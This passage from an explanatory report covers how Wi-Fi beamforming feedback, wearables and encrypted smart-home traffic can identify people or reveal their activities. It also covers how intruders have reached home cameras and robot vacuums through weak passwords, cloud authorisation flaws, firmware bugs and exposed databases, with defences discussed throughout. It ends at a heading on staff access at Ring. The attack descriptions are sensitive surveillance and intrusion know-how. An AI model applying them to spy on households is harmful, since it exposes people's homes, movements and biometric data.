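### Why beamforming feedback is easier to read

Wi-Fi 5 introduced an option called beamforming. A router with several antennas adjusts the signal from each one so that the waves reinforce one another at the phone or laptop they are meant for. To do this, the router must know what the channel looks like from the other end, so it regularly asks for a report:

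1. The router announces a measurement and sends a packet that contains only known training signals.
2. The phone uses the packet to estimate H for each subcarrier.
3. The phone factorises H into three matrices, H = USV†, and keeps the first columns of V. These describe the combinations of router antennas that reach the phone best.
4. The phone converts those columns into a few angles, rounds them and sends them back.

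The angles are the beamforming feedback information (BFI). In the simplest case, the router has two antennas and the phone has one, and the phone reports two angles per subcarrier. One is the phase difference between the two incoming signals. The other, ψ, is the arctangent of the second signal's strength divided by the first's. If the strengths are 3 and 4, ψ is arctan(4/3), or about 53 degrees. If somebody steps into the room and the strengths become 4 and 3, ψ falls to about 37 degrees. If both signals simply double in strength, neither angle changes. BFI therefore contains less information than CSI, but it still captures the changes in relative strength and phase that a moving body causes.

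Under the Wi-Fi standard, devices send these angles without encryption. An eavesdropper can capture them without the network's password, using an ordinary laptop with its Wi-Fi card in monitor mode, which records every packet in range. The laptop's position hardly matters, because BFI describes the path between the router and each device that answers it, which may include a television, a speaker and several phones. Someone collecting CSI has to place their equipment where they want to observe, because they measure only the path between the router and that equipment. Intruders who take over a Wi-Fi device already in the building would not need to be nearby.

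The compression also hides less than it appears to. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, reconstructed CSI from captured BFI and used it to fool experimental systems that use CSI to authenticate devices or people. When the victim's device had one antenna, a single attempt succeeded more than 93% of the time. When it had several, the attack succeeded within five attempts 73% of the time on average.

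### The BFId experiment

Todt and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested whether BFI alone could identify a person. In November 2024 they recorded 197 people walking through a Wi-Fi signal, capturing BFI and CSI at the same time on two separate networks. Antennas covered the walking path from four perspectives: one in line with it, two across it at different heights, and one from the neighbouring room. Participants walked back and forth normally 20 times, then ten times in each of four other styles: with a backpack, carrying a crate of bottles, through a turnstile, and fast.

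Of the study's 197 participants, the researchers tested 161 with BFI and 170 with CSI, because technical faults spoiled some of the recordings. Press accounts can give the impression that the system recognised all 197.

An average walk produced 40 BFI reports, at about ten per second, and each report contained 740 numbers. The researchers fed these sequences, with almost no prior signal processing, into an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequential data. They trained it on 80% of the normal walks, about 32 per person, and tested whether it could identify the walker in the other 20%, about eight per person. It was correct 99.5% of the time, averaged over five random splits, compared with 0.6% for random guessing among 161 people.

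The same kind of network was less accurate with CSI, at 84.3% according to the paper's comparison table and 82.4% according to its text. This surprised the researchers, because a phone computes BFI from CSI, so BFI cannot contain more information. They suggest that the compression may remove noise, and that the BFI measurements may have captured more spatial detail than their CSI recordings did. CSI still poses a privacy risk, since LW-WiID, an earlier method designed for CSI, identified people more accurately than the researchers' simple network did when they ran it on their own recordings.

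BFI identification also worked well under harder conditions. Removing reports from each walk made little difference, and accuracy stayed above 90% when the network trained on only 20% of the walks, about eight walks or roughly half a minute of data per person. The network also recognised people in the other four walking styles after learning only their normal walk, though accuracy was somewhat lower for fast walking and the turnstile. With CSI, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% for the backpack and the crate, and to around 10% for fast walking and the turnstile.

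Such high accuracy could mean that the network had learned something about each recording session, such as the position of a chair, instead of the person. To check this, the researchers tested the network on recordings of the empty room made between participants. Given two guesses, it identified the person who had just left or was about to arrive only 2.3% of the time, close to chance. This makes it unlikely that the network relied on the room, but it may still have relied partly on the clothes and shoes people wore that day.

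### How far the BFId result reaches

The network can only return one of the 161 people it was trained on, so it would misidentify any stranger who walked past. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test people outside the training data. Their accuracy figure is therefore not comparable to the false match rates of face recognition systems. A system used in a street or shop would mostly detect strangers and would need to reject them reliably.

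An attacker also needs earlier recordings labelled by person. The paper suggests that the label could be the hardware address a phone broadcasts. An eavesdropper near a café could record somebody walking past with their phone on several days, then recognise their walk on the day they leave the phone at home to attend a protest. The eavesdropper could link these appearances to one person without knowing their name, although other information might reveal it later.

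Participation took at most an hour, so the training and test walks were recorded close together, and the results don't establish that the system would recognise the same person a month later in different shoes. The participants came from a student panel and had an average age of 23. The researchers asked them not to wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels. This could have made identification easier by exposing leg movement, though the researchers note that it could also have made it harder because people dressed more alike. They list long-term reliability, moving objects and interference from other networks among the questions still to be studied.

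Accuracy dropped most when the point of view changed. When the researchers trained the network on the antennas in line with the path and tested it from any other perspective, accuracy fell below 5%. When they trained it on one of the two antenna positions that differed only in height and tested it on the other, accuracy was just over 25% at best. A model trained in someone's hallway would therefore be of little use for identifying them in an airport.

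A home is a much easier target because the router and television rarely move, the same few people use the same hallway every day, and an eavesdropper next door could collect weeks of recordings. Telling four people apart is also far easier than telling 161 apart. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the risk of this kind of long-term observation than for the risk of tracking strangers across a city.

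### Whether Wi-Fi recognition carries over to new places

In *WhoFi*, Avola, Emam and colleagues (2025) take an approach closer to face recognition. Their network turns a CSI recording into a template and compares it with stored ones. In principle, such a system could enrol a new person without retraining. The best version ranked the right person first 95.5% of the time, but the existing dataset contained only 14 people taking short walks in one test area. Each person contributed 60 recordings, some in a T-shirt, some with a coat added and some with a coat and backpack. The training and test sets together contain all 840 recordings, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would work with people or rooms it has not seen.

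The paper calls the method "privacy-preserving" because it uses no pictures. That description is hard to accept for a system built to recognise people, possibly through a wall and without their knowledge. Todt and colleagues found similar language in many earlier papers on Wi-Fi identification, and they classify the technique as an attack on privacy.

More recent work has directly tested performance in new rooms, though for tasks other than identification. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, used BFI to distinguish 12 activities, such as squatting, jumping and walking, performed by eight people. Accuracy was 90.2% overall, between 86.6% and 87.8% in a room new to the system, and 87.2% on average for a person new to it.

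These figures suggest that Wi-Fi can reveal what people are doing even in an unfamiliar room. But the researchers made the task easier by rearranging the antennas on two routers to get a sharper view and by placing the equipment in the same layout in every room. The system's body-pose results are also weaker than they first appear. It located joints with an average error of 8.6 centimetres, but a program that ignored the signal and always returned the average pose had an error of only 12.9 centimetres.

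*PINSIGHT* (Kortz, Paar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an eavesdropper could use BFI to work out a PIN as somebody typed it on a phone, and separated the effect of the room from the effect of the layout. An earlier attack, WiKI-Eve, had reportedly recovered six-digit PINs within 100 guesses in more than 75% of cases, including in new rooms and with new users and phones. People never type exactly the same way twice, which makes it hard to tell why such an attack succeeds or fails. The researchers therefore had a robot arm with an artificial hand enter 172,800 PINs in 16 rooms, with five router positions, four Wi-Fi channels and three positions of a metal reflector.

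The radio channel between the phone and the router can be written as a sum:

H = H(direct) + H(surroundings) + H(hand)

A new room or a moved chair changes the second term, the background, but not the signal from the typing. A neural network can learn to filter out the background. Moving the router also changes the third term, because the waves reach and leave the hand at different angles, so the same keystroke produces a different signal.

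The researchers built a stronger version of WiKI-Eve, which placed the correct PIN among its top 100 guesses 88% of the time in an unfamiliar room but only about 46% of the time with an unfamiliar router position. Moving the router just a few centimetres changed how the hand affected the signal. The researchers mapped this effect at each point above the phone, and the correlation between the maps from before and after the move was 0.95 for a move of 1 centimetre, 0.56 for 5 and 0.13 for 15. The attack also worked less well on other phones. The success rate was below 10% for nine of 12 other phones, and even a second iPhone 13, the model used in training, reached only about 40%.

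A real attacker would probably do worse, since the robot typed with perfect regularity and the software knew exactly when each key was pressed. Kortz and colleagues conclude that the practical danger is in places where the layout is fixed, such as payment terminals. Their explanation also fits the BFId and activity results. In BFId, recognition failed when the perspective changed, while activity recognition still worked in a different room with the same layout. BFId used only one site, so it is unclear whether gait recognition would also work after a change of room.

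### Defences against Wi-Fi sensing

Encrypting BFI would stop outsiders from reading it with an ordinary laptop, but Todt and colleagues warn that this would require changing the Wi-Fi standard and could make some devices incompatible. Encryption would not stop somebody who already has the network's credentials. An attacker could also go back to measuring CSI, which depends on the radio signal and not on the contents of a packet. Kortz and colleagues therefore consider encryption insufficient on its own, but it would force attackers to use specialised equipment and place it carefully, which would put the attack out of reach of many casual eavesdroppers. Neither paper measured how encryption would affect speed or battery life.

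Turning beamforming off removes the reports but slows the network somewhat, particularly at medium range. Exposure already varies between products. Kortz and colleagues found that some routers never requested BFI even with beamforming on. Requesting it less often protects less, since removing reports barely reduced BFId's accuracy.

Other defences add noise to the signal. In prototypes, a transmitter or a separate reflecting surface distorts the training patterns so that an eavesdropper gets a misleading picture. According to Todt and colleagues, these prototypes greatly reduced the accuracy of CSI sensing, but they ran on laboratory radios and would probably reduce bandwidth. Nobody has established how well they work against BFI. Too much distortion in the reports would make the router aim its signal badly and lose packets. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11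 CSI Feedback* (2025) proposes adding calibrated noise to the feedback to give a formal privacy guarantee while preserving connection quality. According to the paper, simpler measures, such as coarser rounding and random choice of antennas, offer no such guarantee and often weaken beamforming. Todt and colleagues reviewed earlier defences against Wi-Fi sensing and found none that looked promising for real-world use.

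A different defence suits companies that sense movement deliberately, for example to detect falls, and send the results to a cloud service. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that processes CSI into a compact set of features and adds noise before the data leave the device. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what is published. A smaller parameter ε means more noise and a tighter limit. The method adds less noise to the parts of the signal that matter most for the intended task.

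The researchers tested it on recordings of six people in five locations, with these results:

| Measure | No noise | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker identifies the person | 82.5% | 35.8% | 27.1% | 16.7% |
| Attacker identifies the location | 71.2% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 20.0% |
| System recognises the activity | 89.7% | 86.3% | 83.5% | – |

At ε = 1, the system's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points, while the attacker's fell by almost 47. More delicate measurements were affected more. The average error in estimating breathing rate rose from 0.92 to 1.18 breaths per minute, and the error in locating joints from 58 to 66 millimetres.

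The trade-off looks good, although the attacker still did about twice as well as chance at ε = 1, and the group had only six people. The main guarantee also covers only a single three-second recording. A sensor running continuously would release 1,200 of these an hour, and the privacy loss adds up. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that a device could stop releasing data or add more noise once the total loss reaches a fixed limit. Their method doesn't protect the BFI that a phone broadcasts to its router, because that data never passes through the noise-adding step.

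In 2025 the IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standards, made Wi-Fi sensing easier to build into products by publishing 802.11bf, which gives devices a common way to request and exchange sensing measurements. Todt and colleagues wrote that the planned standard had no privacy protections and urged the IEEE to add some or abandon beamforming. Safeguards for the new sensing messages would still leave a gap unless they also covered the ordinary beamforming reports that millions of existing devices send.

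### Gait and heartbeat from wearables

A watch or fitness band records a person's movement much more directly than Wi-Fi does. Its accelerometer measures acceleration in three directions many times a second. Software divides the recording into steps, and a neural network learns how one person's steps differ from another's. *Deep Learning-Based Gait Recognition Using Smartphones in the Wild* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 118 people carrying phones, which contain the same kind of sensor. The participants walked where and how they liked, and the system identified them with more than 93% accuracy.

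Many wearables also have an optical pulse sensor, which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back as blood flows past. The shape of each pulse wave depends partly on the person's heart and arteries, so it can help identify people when heart rate alone would not. *CorNET* (Biswas, Everson et al., 2019) identified 20 people from wrist recordings made during exercise, with an average accuracy of 96%. The group was small, and the system, like the BFId network, only matched recordings to people already in its training data.

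These results mean that removing names from raw sensor data does not make it anonymous, and summarising the data may not be enough either. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) examined activity records from motion trackers worn by participants in a US national health survey. They reduced the recordings to totals for each 20-minute period and combined them with demographic details. Their software matched 94.9% of 4,720 adults and 87.4% of 2,427 children to the correct records in the 2003–2004 survey. To identify people this way in practice, someone would need another set of activity data with names attached, such as records from an employer's fitness programme. The demographic details also contributed to the matches, so removing them would reduce the risk.

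Limiting how often apps can read the motion sensor gives little protection against gait recognition. Since Android 12, apps without a special permission can take at most 200 readings a second. This limit makes it harder to pick up speech from vibrations, but gait recognition commonly needs only about 50 readings a second. Adding noise to the readings could hide a person's gait, but it would make step counts and fall detection less reliable. A company that needs only a daily step count can avoid the problem by never collecting the raw readings.

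### What encrypted traffic reveals about a household

An observer can usually see the size, timing and direction of traffic from other devices, as with the doorbell's encrypted video. An internet provider can also see the addresses that a home's devices contact, which often reveal the manufacturer. A neighbour within radio range can't see those addresses on a protected Wi-Fi network, but can tell the devices apart and see how much data each one sends.

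Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues (2017) showed in *Spying on the Smart Home* how an observer could use traffic from smart-home devices to build a record of a household's activities without breaking the encryption. The observer first separates the traffic by device, then identifies each device and looks for sudden changes in its sending rate. A sleep monitor sent more data when its user went to bed or got up, a smart plug when somebody switched it on or off, and a camera when it detected motion or its owner watched the live video.

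Machine learning can largely automate the analysis of smart-home network traffic. Acar, Fereidooni and colleagues (2020), in *Peek-a-Boo*, identified the states and actions of common smart-home devices with more than 90% accuracy from traffic alone. Trimananda, Varmarken and colleagues (2020), in *Packet-Level Signatures for Smart Home Devices*, found that an event as simple as switching on a lamp often produces a short, distinctive sequence of packet lengths. Their software detected more than 97% of such events on average.

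This kind of analysis identifies events, and only sometimes people. A lamp switched on at 6 a.m. does not by itself show who switched it on, but the time is enough to tell two residents apart if one gets up at six and the other at nine. If someone lives alone, the activity can be attributed to them. An observer could also learn when the house is empty, which may be more useful to a burglar than knowing who lives there.

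A virtual private network (VPN) gathers all the traffic into one encrypted stream and hides the destination addresses from the internet provider. This makes devices harder to tell apart, but a burst of data can still stand out in a quiet home. Padding goes further by adding dummy data so that the traffic looks the same whatever people are doing. In 2017 tests, Apthorpe and colleagues found that an extra 40 kilobytes a second was enough to hide user activity. If padding runs all day at that rate, it adds about 3.5 gigabytes a day, or just over 100 gigabytes a month. Many home connections could handle this, but it would use up much of a limited data plan.

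The group was less optimistic two years later. *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* (2019) concludes that firewalls, VPNs and constant padding all fail to hide activity well enough without using too much data. It proposes sending padding only during real events and at randomly chosen other times. If a home produces nine false events for every real one, an observer who treats every burst of traffic as genuine will be wrong nine times out of ten. More false events give better protection but use more data, so a household can choose how to balance the two. The false events have to resemble real use. If a camera appeared to detect visitors at four every morning, an observer would soon realize that those events were fake.

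## How intruders reach cameras, microphones and stored data

An intruder who gets into a camera, or into the cloud service behind it, can watch what is happening in a house, while an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted traffic has to guess. Weak passwords, careless cloud permissions, faulty device software and poorly guarded central databases have all let outsiders in. Owners can change a weak password, but they cannot see or repair a mistake in the manufacturer's cloud.

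### Weak passwords

On 30 November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people over the hacking of about 120,000 internet-connected cameras. According to The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, the cameras were in homes, businesses, hospitals and saunas, and people commonly used them to monitor children or pets. The police believe the suspects worked separately. Financial News' *120,000 Home and Business IP Cameras Hacked* (2025) gives the figures for each:

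| Suspect | Cameras hacked | What the suspect did with the footage | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 63,000 | Made and sold 545 videos | 35 million won (about $24,000) |
| B | About 70,000 | Made and sold 648 videos | 18 million won (about $12,000) |
| C | 15,000 | Stored it; no evidence of sale or distribution | None known |
| D | 136 | Stored it; no evidence of sale or distribution | None known |

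These figures add up to about 148,000 cameras, well above the police total, and the police did not explain the difference. Several suspects may have entered the same cameras, since the passwords were easy to guess. Police found that they used patterns such as repeated characters or sequences of numbers and letters.

Passwords like these allow break-ins on a large scale, because an intruder who doesn't care whose camera it is can try the same few passwords on every camera within reach. If 1% of a million reachable cameras share a password, trying it once on each opens 10,000 of them. Locking a camera after five wrong attempts would hardly slow this attack.

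The police did not name the cameras' makers, so it is unclear whether owners chose the passwords or the cameras came with them. Sangjin Lee, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told the New York Times that buyers often keep the factory password. He called the failure to require a password change "a fundamental flaw in the product". South Korea's science ministry said it was considering a rule to stop home cameras from working until the user sets a complex username and password.

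Videos from suspects A and B made up about 62% of uploads to one illegal site in the previous year. Some of the charges involve material showing children, and police also arrested three people for buying or viewing such recordings.

The two sellers produced fewer than one video for every 100 cameras they broke into. The other owners may still have been watched or recorded, because an intruder can watch a camera without saving anything and can save footage without selling it. By the time of the announcement, police had notified people at 58 locations. The head of the police unit investigating the case said he could not tell how many victims there were.

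Intruders may also want footage for reasons other than money. The Star mentions that Iran-backed groups tried to spy on Israel through private security cameras, and that Israeli authorities then advised residents to change their passwords and install updates.

### How one login can open other people's devices

In 2026, the makers' cloud services for the DJI Romo and many Shark robot vacuums checked that a credential was genuine, but then let its holder reach other customers' devices. A better password would not have protected the owners.

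Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding what that party may see or do. A hotel's front door might open for anyone with a valid key card, which is authentication. A bedroom lock must also check that the guest has booked that room, which is authorisation, because otherwise any guest could open any bedroom.

Many IoT devices communicate through a message broker, a server that sorts messages into named topics and passes them between devices, apps and the maker's cloud. The usual protocol is MQTT. A vacuum with the serial number 1001 might publish its battery level every few seconds to a topic named "vacuum/1001/status", and its owner's phone would subscribe to that topic to receive the updates. Commands travel in the other direction, through a topic that the vacuum subscribes to. Brokers can also accept a wildcard subscription, which covers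 many topics at once. An engineer might use one to monitor a whole fleet of devices.

The drone news site DroneXL (2026) explains that the security of this arrangement depends on the broker limiting which topics each client may subscribe to. The table shows what difference these limits make for someone with a valid credential for vacuum 1001.

| Request | Broker that only authenticates | Broker that also authorises |
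|---|---|---|
| Read the status of vacuum 1001 | Allows it | Allows it |
| Read the status of vacuum 1002 | Allows it | Refuses |
| Read messages from every vacuum | Allows it | Refuses |
| Send a command to vacuum 1002 | Allows it | Refuses |

These rules are still needed when the connection is encrypted. Encryption stops a stranger from reading messages on their way to the broker, but the broker decrypts them on arrival and forwards them to every subscriber it has accepted.

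### The DJI Romo

In February 2026, the technology site The Verge reported that an app built to control one DJI Romo robot vacuum got responses from roughly 7,000 vacuums around the world. Digitpatrox reposted the article as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, built the app to steer his new vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's own app communicated with the company's servers. His app then logged in with the token for his own vacuum.

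On 10 February he demonstrated his access to a journalist from The Verge. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. Every three seconds, each robot sent details such as its serial number, the room it was cleaning and the obstacles it had encountered. The robots' internet addresses also indicated roughly where they were. He could access more than 10,000 devices in total, including DJI's portable power stations, which used the same servers.

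The journalist wondered whether the AI tool had invented the robots, so he gave Azdoufal the serial number of a Romo that a colleague was reviewing in another country. Azdoufal correctly reported that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

The evidence about cameras and microphones is less direct. DJI had already blocked access to other people's video, sound and driving controls by the time of the demonstration, so the journalist did not see video from a stranger's vacuum. He did see Azdoufal open the video from his own vacuum without its security PIN. Azdoufal said he had earlier tested remote viewing and listening with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, an executive at a French IT consultancy, said a limited version of the app showed him his own Romo's camera feed before he had paired the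 vacuum. DJI accepted that the flaw had created "a theoretical potential for unauthorized access to live video".

According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026), DJI said it found the fault in an internal review in late January, released a first patch on 8 February that did not reach all its servers, and completed a second on 10 February. About half an hour before the demonstration, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the previous week. By the next morning, Azdoufal had lost access to all the robots, including his own.

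Azdoufal doubts that DJI discovered the flaw itself. He also said two other problems remained, the missing PIN check and one that The Verge considered too serious to describe. According to DroneXL, DJI promised to fix the remaining problem within weeks. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* reports that Azdoufal later shared an email in which DJI offered him $30,000 for one of his findings. DJI confirmed paying a researcher but did not name the researcher or the flaw.

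DJI's statements about abuse differ slightly. It told The Verge that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In a post for customers, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI wrote that it had found no evidence of misuse of user data and did not mention the exceptions. Both statements could be true, but only DJI has the server records needed to check them. The post also lists three security standards to which the Romo is certified, but does not give the certification dates.

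The AI assistant helped Azdoufal reconstruct an undocumented protocol, a tedious job that might otherwise have deterred someone who is not a security professional. It did not create the fault or break any encryption, and the broker supplied other people's data once his app had logged in. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. This case does not show how much easier, since nobody knows how long Azdoufal would have needed on his own. But makers now have less reason to count on outsiders not understanding their protocols.

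### Shark vacuums

Five months later, a researcher who publishes as tokay0 described a similar fault in vacuums from the US company SharkNinja. He took one apart and extracted its certificate, the digital credential it uses to log in to a broker on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the intended design to a private cloud inbox for each vacuum. SharkNinja's rules let one vacuum's certificate be used to read other vacuums' inboxes and put commands in them. Extracting the certificate required physical access to a vacuum, but an attacker could buy one and carry out the rest of the attack over the internet.

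The vacuums' software made the fault more serious because it ran system commands sent through the cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 used this to take control of a second Shark model and watch live video from its camera. He owned both vacuums. The machines he tested also stored maps of the home and the unencrypted Wi-Fi password, which an intruder could use to attack other devices in the house.

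During 24 hours in one AWS region, tokay0 saw messages from vacuums with 1,517,605 different serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) replied to a probe in a way that suggested they would accept remote commands. He did not take control of them, and he said the exact number of vulnerable devices was difficult to estimate. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) adds that one vacuum with older firmware had stricter permissions, so the fault did not affect every Shark product. But the count covered only one region, and a certificate works only in its own region. Tokay0 thought the true total was probably higher.

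SharkNinja took much longer than DJI to fix its fault:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | tokay0 reports the flaw |
| 12 March | SharkNinja acknowledges the report |
| 27 April | SharkNinja says the report is under review |
| 3 July | SharkNinja promises a completion date by 10 July, which it does not provide |
| 13 July | tokay0 publishes his findings but withholds the attack code |
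| 20 July | SharkNinja fixes the flaw |

The fix came 141 days after the first report and seven days after publication. That timing suggests publicity had some influence, though the company may have been close to finishing anyway. Correcting the permission rules in SharkNinja's cloud account would have been enough, with no new software for the vacuums. SharkNinja told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", but did not say in the remarks quoted there whether anyone besides the researcher had used the flaw.

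In *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, Rogerson (2026) quotes penetration tester Edwin Shuttleworth, who called the fault "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The same description fits the Romo, since in both cases an ordinary customer's credential gave access to a fleet of devices. The published evidence shows what an intruder could have done, but does not establish that anyone did it.

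The Verge reports that in 2024 hackers also took over Ecovacs robot vacuums, using them to chase pets and shout racist slurs. Those intruders made themselves obvious to the household, but someone who only wanted to watch would have had good reason to avoid being noticed.

### Faults in a device's own software

An intruder can also get into a camera through an error in its firmware, even if the owner has a strong password and the maker's cloud is secure. The Tapo C200, an inexpensive TP-Link camera that many people use as a baby or pet monitor, had such an error in its login software.

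The camera normally checks a password by challenge and response. It sends the app a value, the app uses the password to compute an answer, and the camera checks that answer. The password never crosses the network. Khoi Tran and Thai Do, researchers at the security company OPSWAT, found another path through the login software that lacked the full check. OPSWAT's *Authentication Bypass and DoS Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that this path could accept a value the camera had just sent as the answer, which could let an intruder log in without the password.

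An attacker could become the camera's administrator in this way without the password, then change its settings and potentially watch live or recorded video. TP-Link's *Security Advisory* (2026) lists the same fault in another camera, the Tapo C120. A second flaw in the C200 let an attacker crash the camera's management service by sending an oversized piece of data. The crash would not reveal any video, but it could temporarily lock the owner out.

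OPSWAT reported the flaws on 16 April 2026. TP-Link confirmed them on 10 July and released corrected firmware for the C200 on 18 August, about a month before most press coverage. Unlike a change to cloud permissions, new firmware protects only the cameras that install it. OPSWAT had also found a more serious flaw that could give an attacker complete control of the camera. In September it was still withholding the details while TP-Link worked on a fix.

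To exploit the login flaw, an attacker must be able to reach the camera over the local network. Muncaster (2026), in *Zero-Day Flaw in TP-Link Cameras Enables Covert Eavesdropping*, quotes Dahvid Schloss of the security firm Suzu Labs, who considers the flaw less dangerous than it sounds and says that someone who has got that far into a home network is "not after the baby monitor".

That argument is reasonable for a criminal looking for bank details, but much weaker for a former partner or lodger who already has the Wi-Fi password and may want to see what the baby monitor shows. A stolen Wi-Fi password, such as the ones the Shark vacuums stored, would also help an outsider within radio range.

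Some cameras can be reached directly from the internet because their owners have set the router to forward outside connections to them, usually to view the camera while away. Schloss regards this as uncommon in homes, but *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), an earlier analysis of different flaws in the same model, reported that about 25,000 of these cameras were directly exposed to the internet. The analysis appeared eight months before the 2026 fix, and it is unclear how many of those cameras had the later login flaw.

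TP-Link also said that exploiting a password-recovery flaw in its VIGI business cameras required local access. But ThaiCERT's *TP-Link Releases Patch for CVE-2026-0629* reports that in October 2025 researchers found more than 2,500 vulnerable VIGI devices reachable from the internet, even though they scanned for only some of the affected models.

Faulty update software can have wider effects than a faulty login because it lets an attacker replace the device's programs. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers several Ecovacs models that did not properly check the integrity of downloaded code and relied on a cryptographic key built into the product. An attacker could exploit these flaws to send the devices malicious updates.

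### Central databases

An intruder who breaks into a company's central systems may not need to attack any device. Verkada, a Californian company, sells cloud-connected cameras to organisations such as hospitals and schools. In March 2021, intruders broke into a server that its support staff used and obtained credentials for customers' cameras. The credentials gave access to about 150,000 cameras, according to The Star, though Verkada concluded that the intruders had viewed video or images from 97 customers. Verkada agreed in 2024 to pay nearly $3 million to settle a US government lawsuit.

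BioStar 2 is a more worrying example for biometric data. The South Korean company Suprema sold it to control entry to buildings by fingerprint or face. In August 2019, Noam Rotem and Ran Locar, researchers working with the review site vpnMentor, found a BioStar 2 database that anyone could open over the internet. They reported that it held 27.8 million records, including fingerprints of more than a million people, face-recognition data, logs of who had entered which building, and unencrypted passwords. They could also change records, so an intruder could in principle add their own fingerprint to someone else's account and enter the building.

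Suprema closed the database about a week after the researchers found it and said the incident affected only a limited number of customers using its cloud service. The researchers showed that outsiders could copy the data, but not that a criminal had done so before them. Closing the database did not resolve that uncertainty, which matters because people cannot replace their fingerprints.

vpnMentor criticised Suprema for storing usable fingerprint data and not hashes. Ordinary hashing does not work for fingerprints, but Suprema could have used template protection, or at least encryption with the key stored elsewhere.

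Photographs can do similar harm even when a company has never turned them into templates. In 2017, according to DroneXL, the security researcher Kevin Finisterre found private cloud keys that DJI developers had left in public code. The keys gave him access to customers' flight logs, passport scans and driving licences. In July 2025, intruders copied about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women exchange warnings about men they date. About 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that users had supplied to verify their accounts.

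### Botnets

Many intruders who take over a camera want to add it to a botnet, a group of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, and have no interest in its pictures. The malicious software usually spreads by scanning the internet for devices with factory passwords or known flaws. It installs a small program on each device it can enter, and the program waits for instructions.

In 2016 Mirai, the best-known IoT botnet, broke into devices by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. At its peak it controlled some 600,000 devices, many of them cameras, video recorders and routers. Its operators used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. Operators of other botnets rent out their victims' home internet connections, so that a customer's activity appears to come from an ordinary household.

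Neither business needs recordings. Copying video from hundreds of thousands of cameras would take a lot of storage, and the heavy uploads might alert owners. The software on a recruited camera may even be unable to read the picture. The size of a botnet is therefore a very poor measure of how many people have had their recordings stolen.

A camera's recruitment into a botnet is still a warning sign that someone could use it to spy. If a botnet can enter the camera with a factory password, a person who wants to watch can do the same. A botnet operator with enough control to install software could often add a program that takes pictures, or sell the access to someone who would.

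### How common each route is

Nobody publishes a reliable count of how many home cameras intruders enter each year, or by which route. Adding or ranking the large numbers in these cases would also be misleading, because they measure different things. South Korean police counted cameras that suspects had entered. The Shark figure is the number of vacuums that answered a probe, and the Tapo figure is the number of cameras reachable from the internet.

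Weak passwords have the clearest record of large-scale abuse among these cases. Exploiting them takes little skill, and the South Korean suspects each worked alone. But password crimes may also be unusually easy to document, because sellers advertise stolen footage and the police can then look for its source. Suspects C and D entered more than 15,000 cameras, and nothing on a video site would have revealed this if they had not been caught.

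Cloud flaws mostly become public when a researcher or a curious owner tests a product and publishes the findings. The maker holds the records of earlier access but may not have kept enough to reconstruct what happened. These flaws can also be missing from public catalogues. When tokay0 published his findings, the Shark flaw had no CVE number, the identifier security databases use for a vulnerability, and SharkNinja had questioned whether it needed one. The Tapo flaws received CVE numbers before the fix came out. Counting catalogue entries could therefore overstate device software's share of the problem.

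A catalogue entry does not show that anyone has exploited the flaw, either. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-15315* (2026), which tracks the Tapo login flaw, listed no known exploitation as of 16 November 2026, although attack code was publicly available. It gave an estimated 0.5% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days. Such estimates rely on detected attacks, and the data would probably not include a former partner who secretly accessed one camera.

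Media attention also distorts perceptions of the risk. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new database in which most robot weaknesses can be attacked without touching the machine, but concludes that the practical risk to most British households is small. Both can be true because a flaw can be easy to exploit and still attract few attackers.

Testing a set of products before anyone reports an incident avoids some of this bias. South Korean government agencies did so with robot vacuums in 2025. According to The Verge, they found that intruders could view the camera of a Dreame model and steal photos from an Ecovacs and a Narwal, while Samsung and LG models received high marks and a Roborock did fine. Six brands are too few to estimate how many vacuums on the market are vulnerable, but the results show that robot vacuums can differ considerably in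 security.

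## How recordings reach staff, contractors, AI training and police

Strangers can see or hear a household's recordings without hacking anything, because device makers have let their own staff open them, sent them to outside companies for labelling, and given them to the police. Owners have often accepted some of this in the terms of service, but bystanders usually haven't agreed to any of it.

### Staff access at Ring

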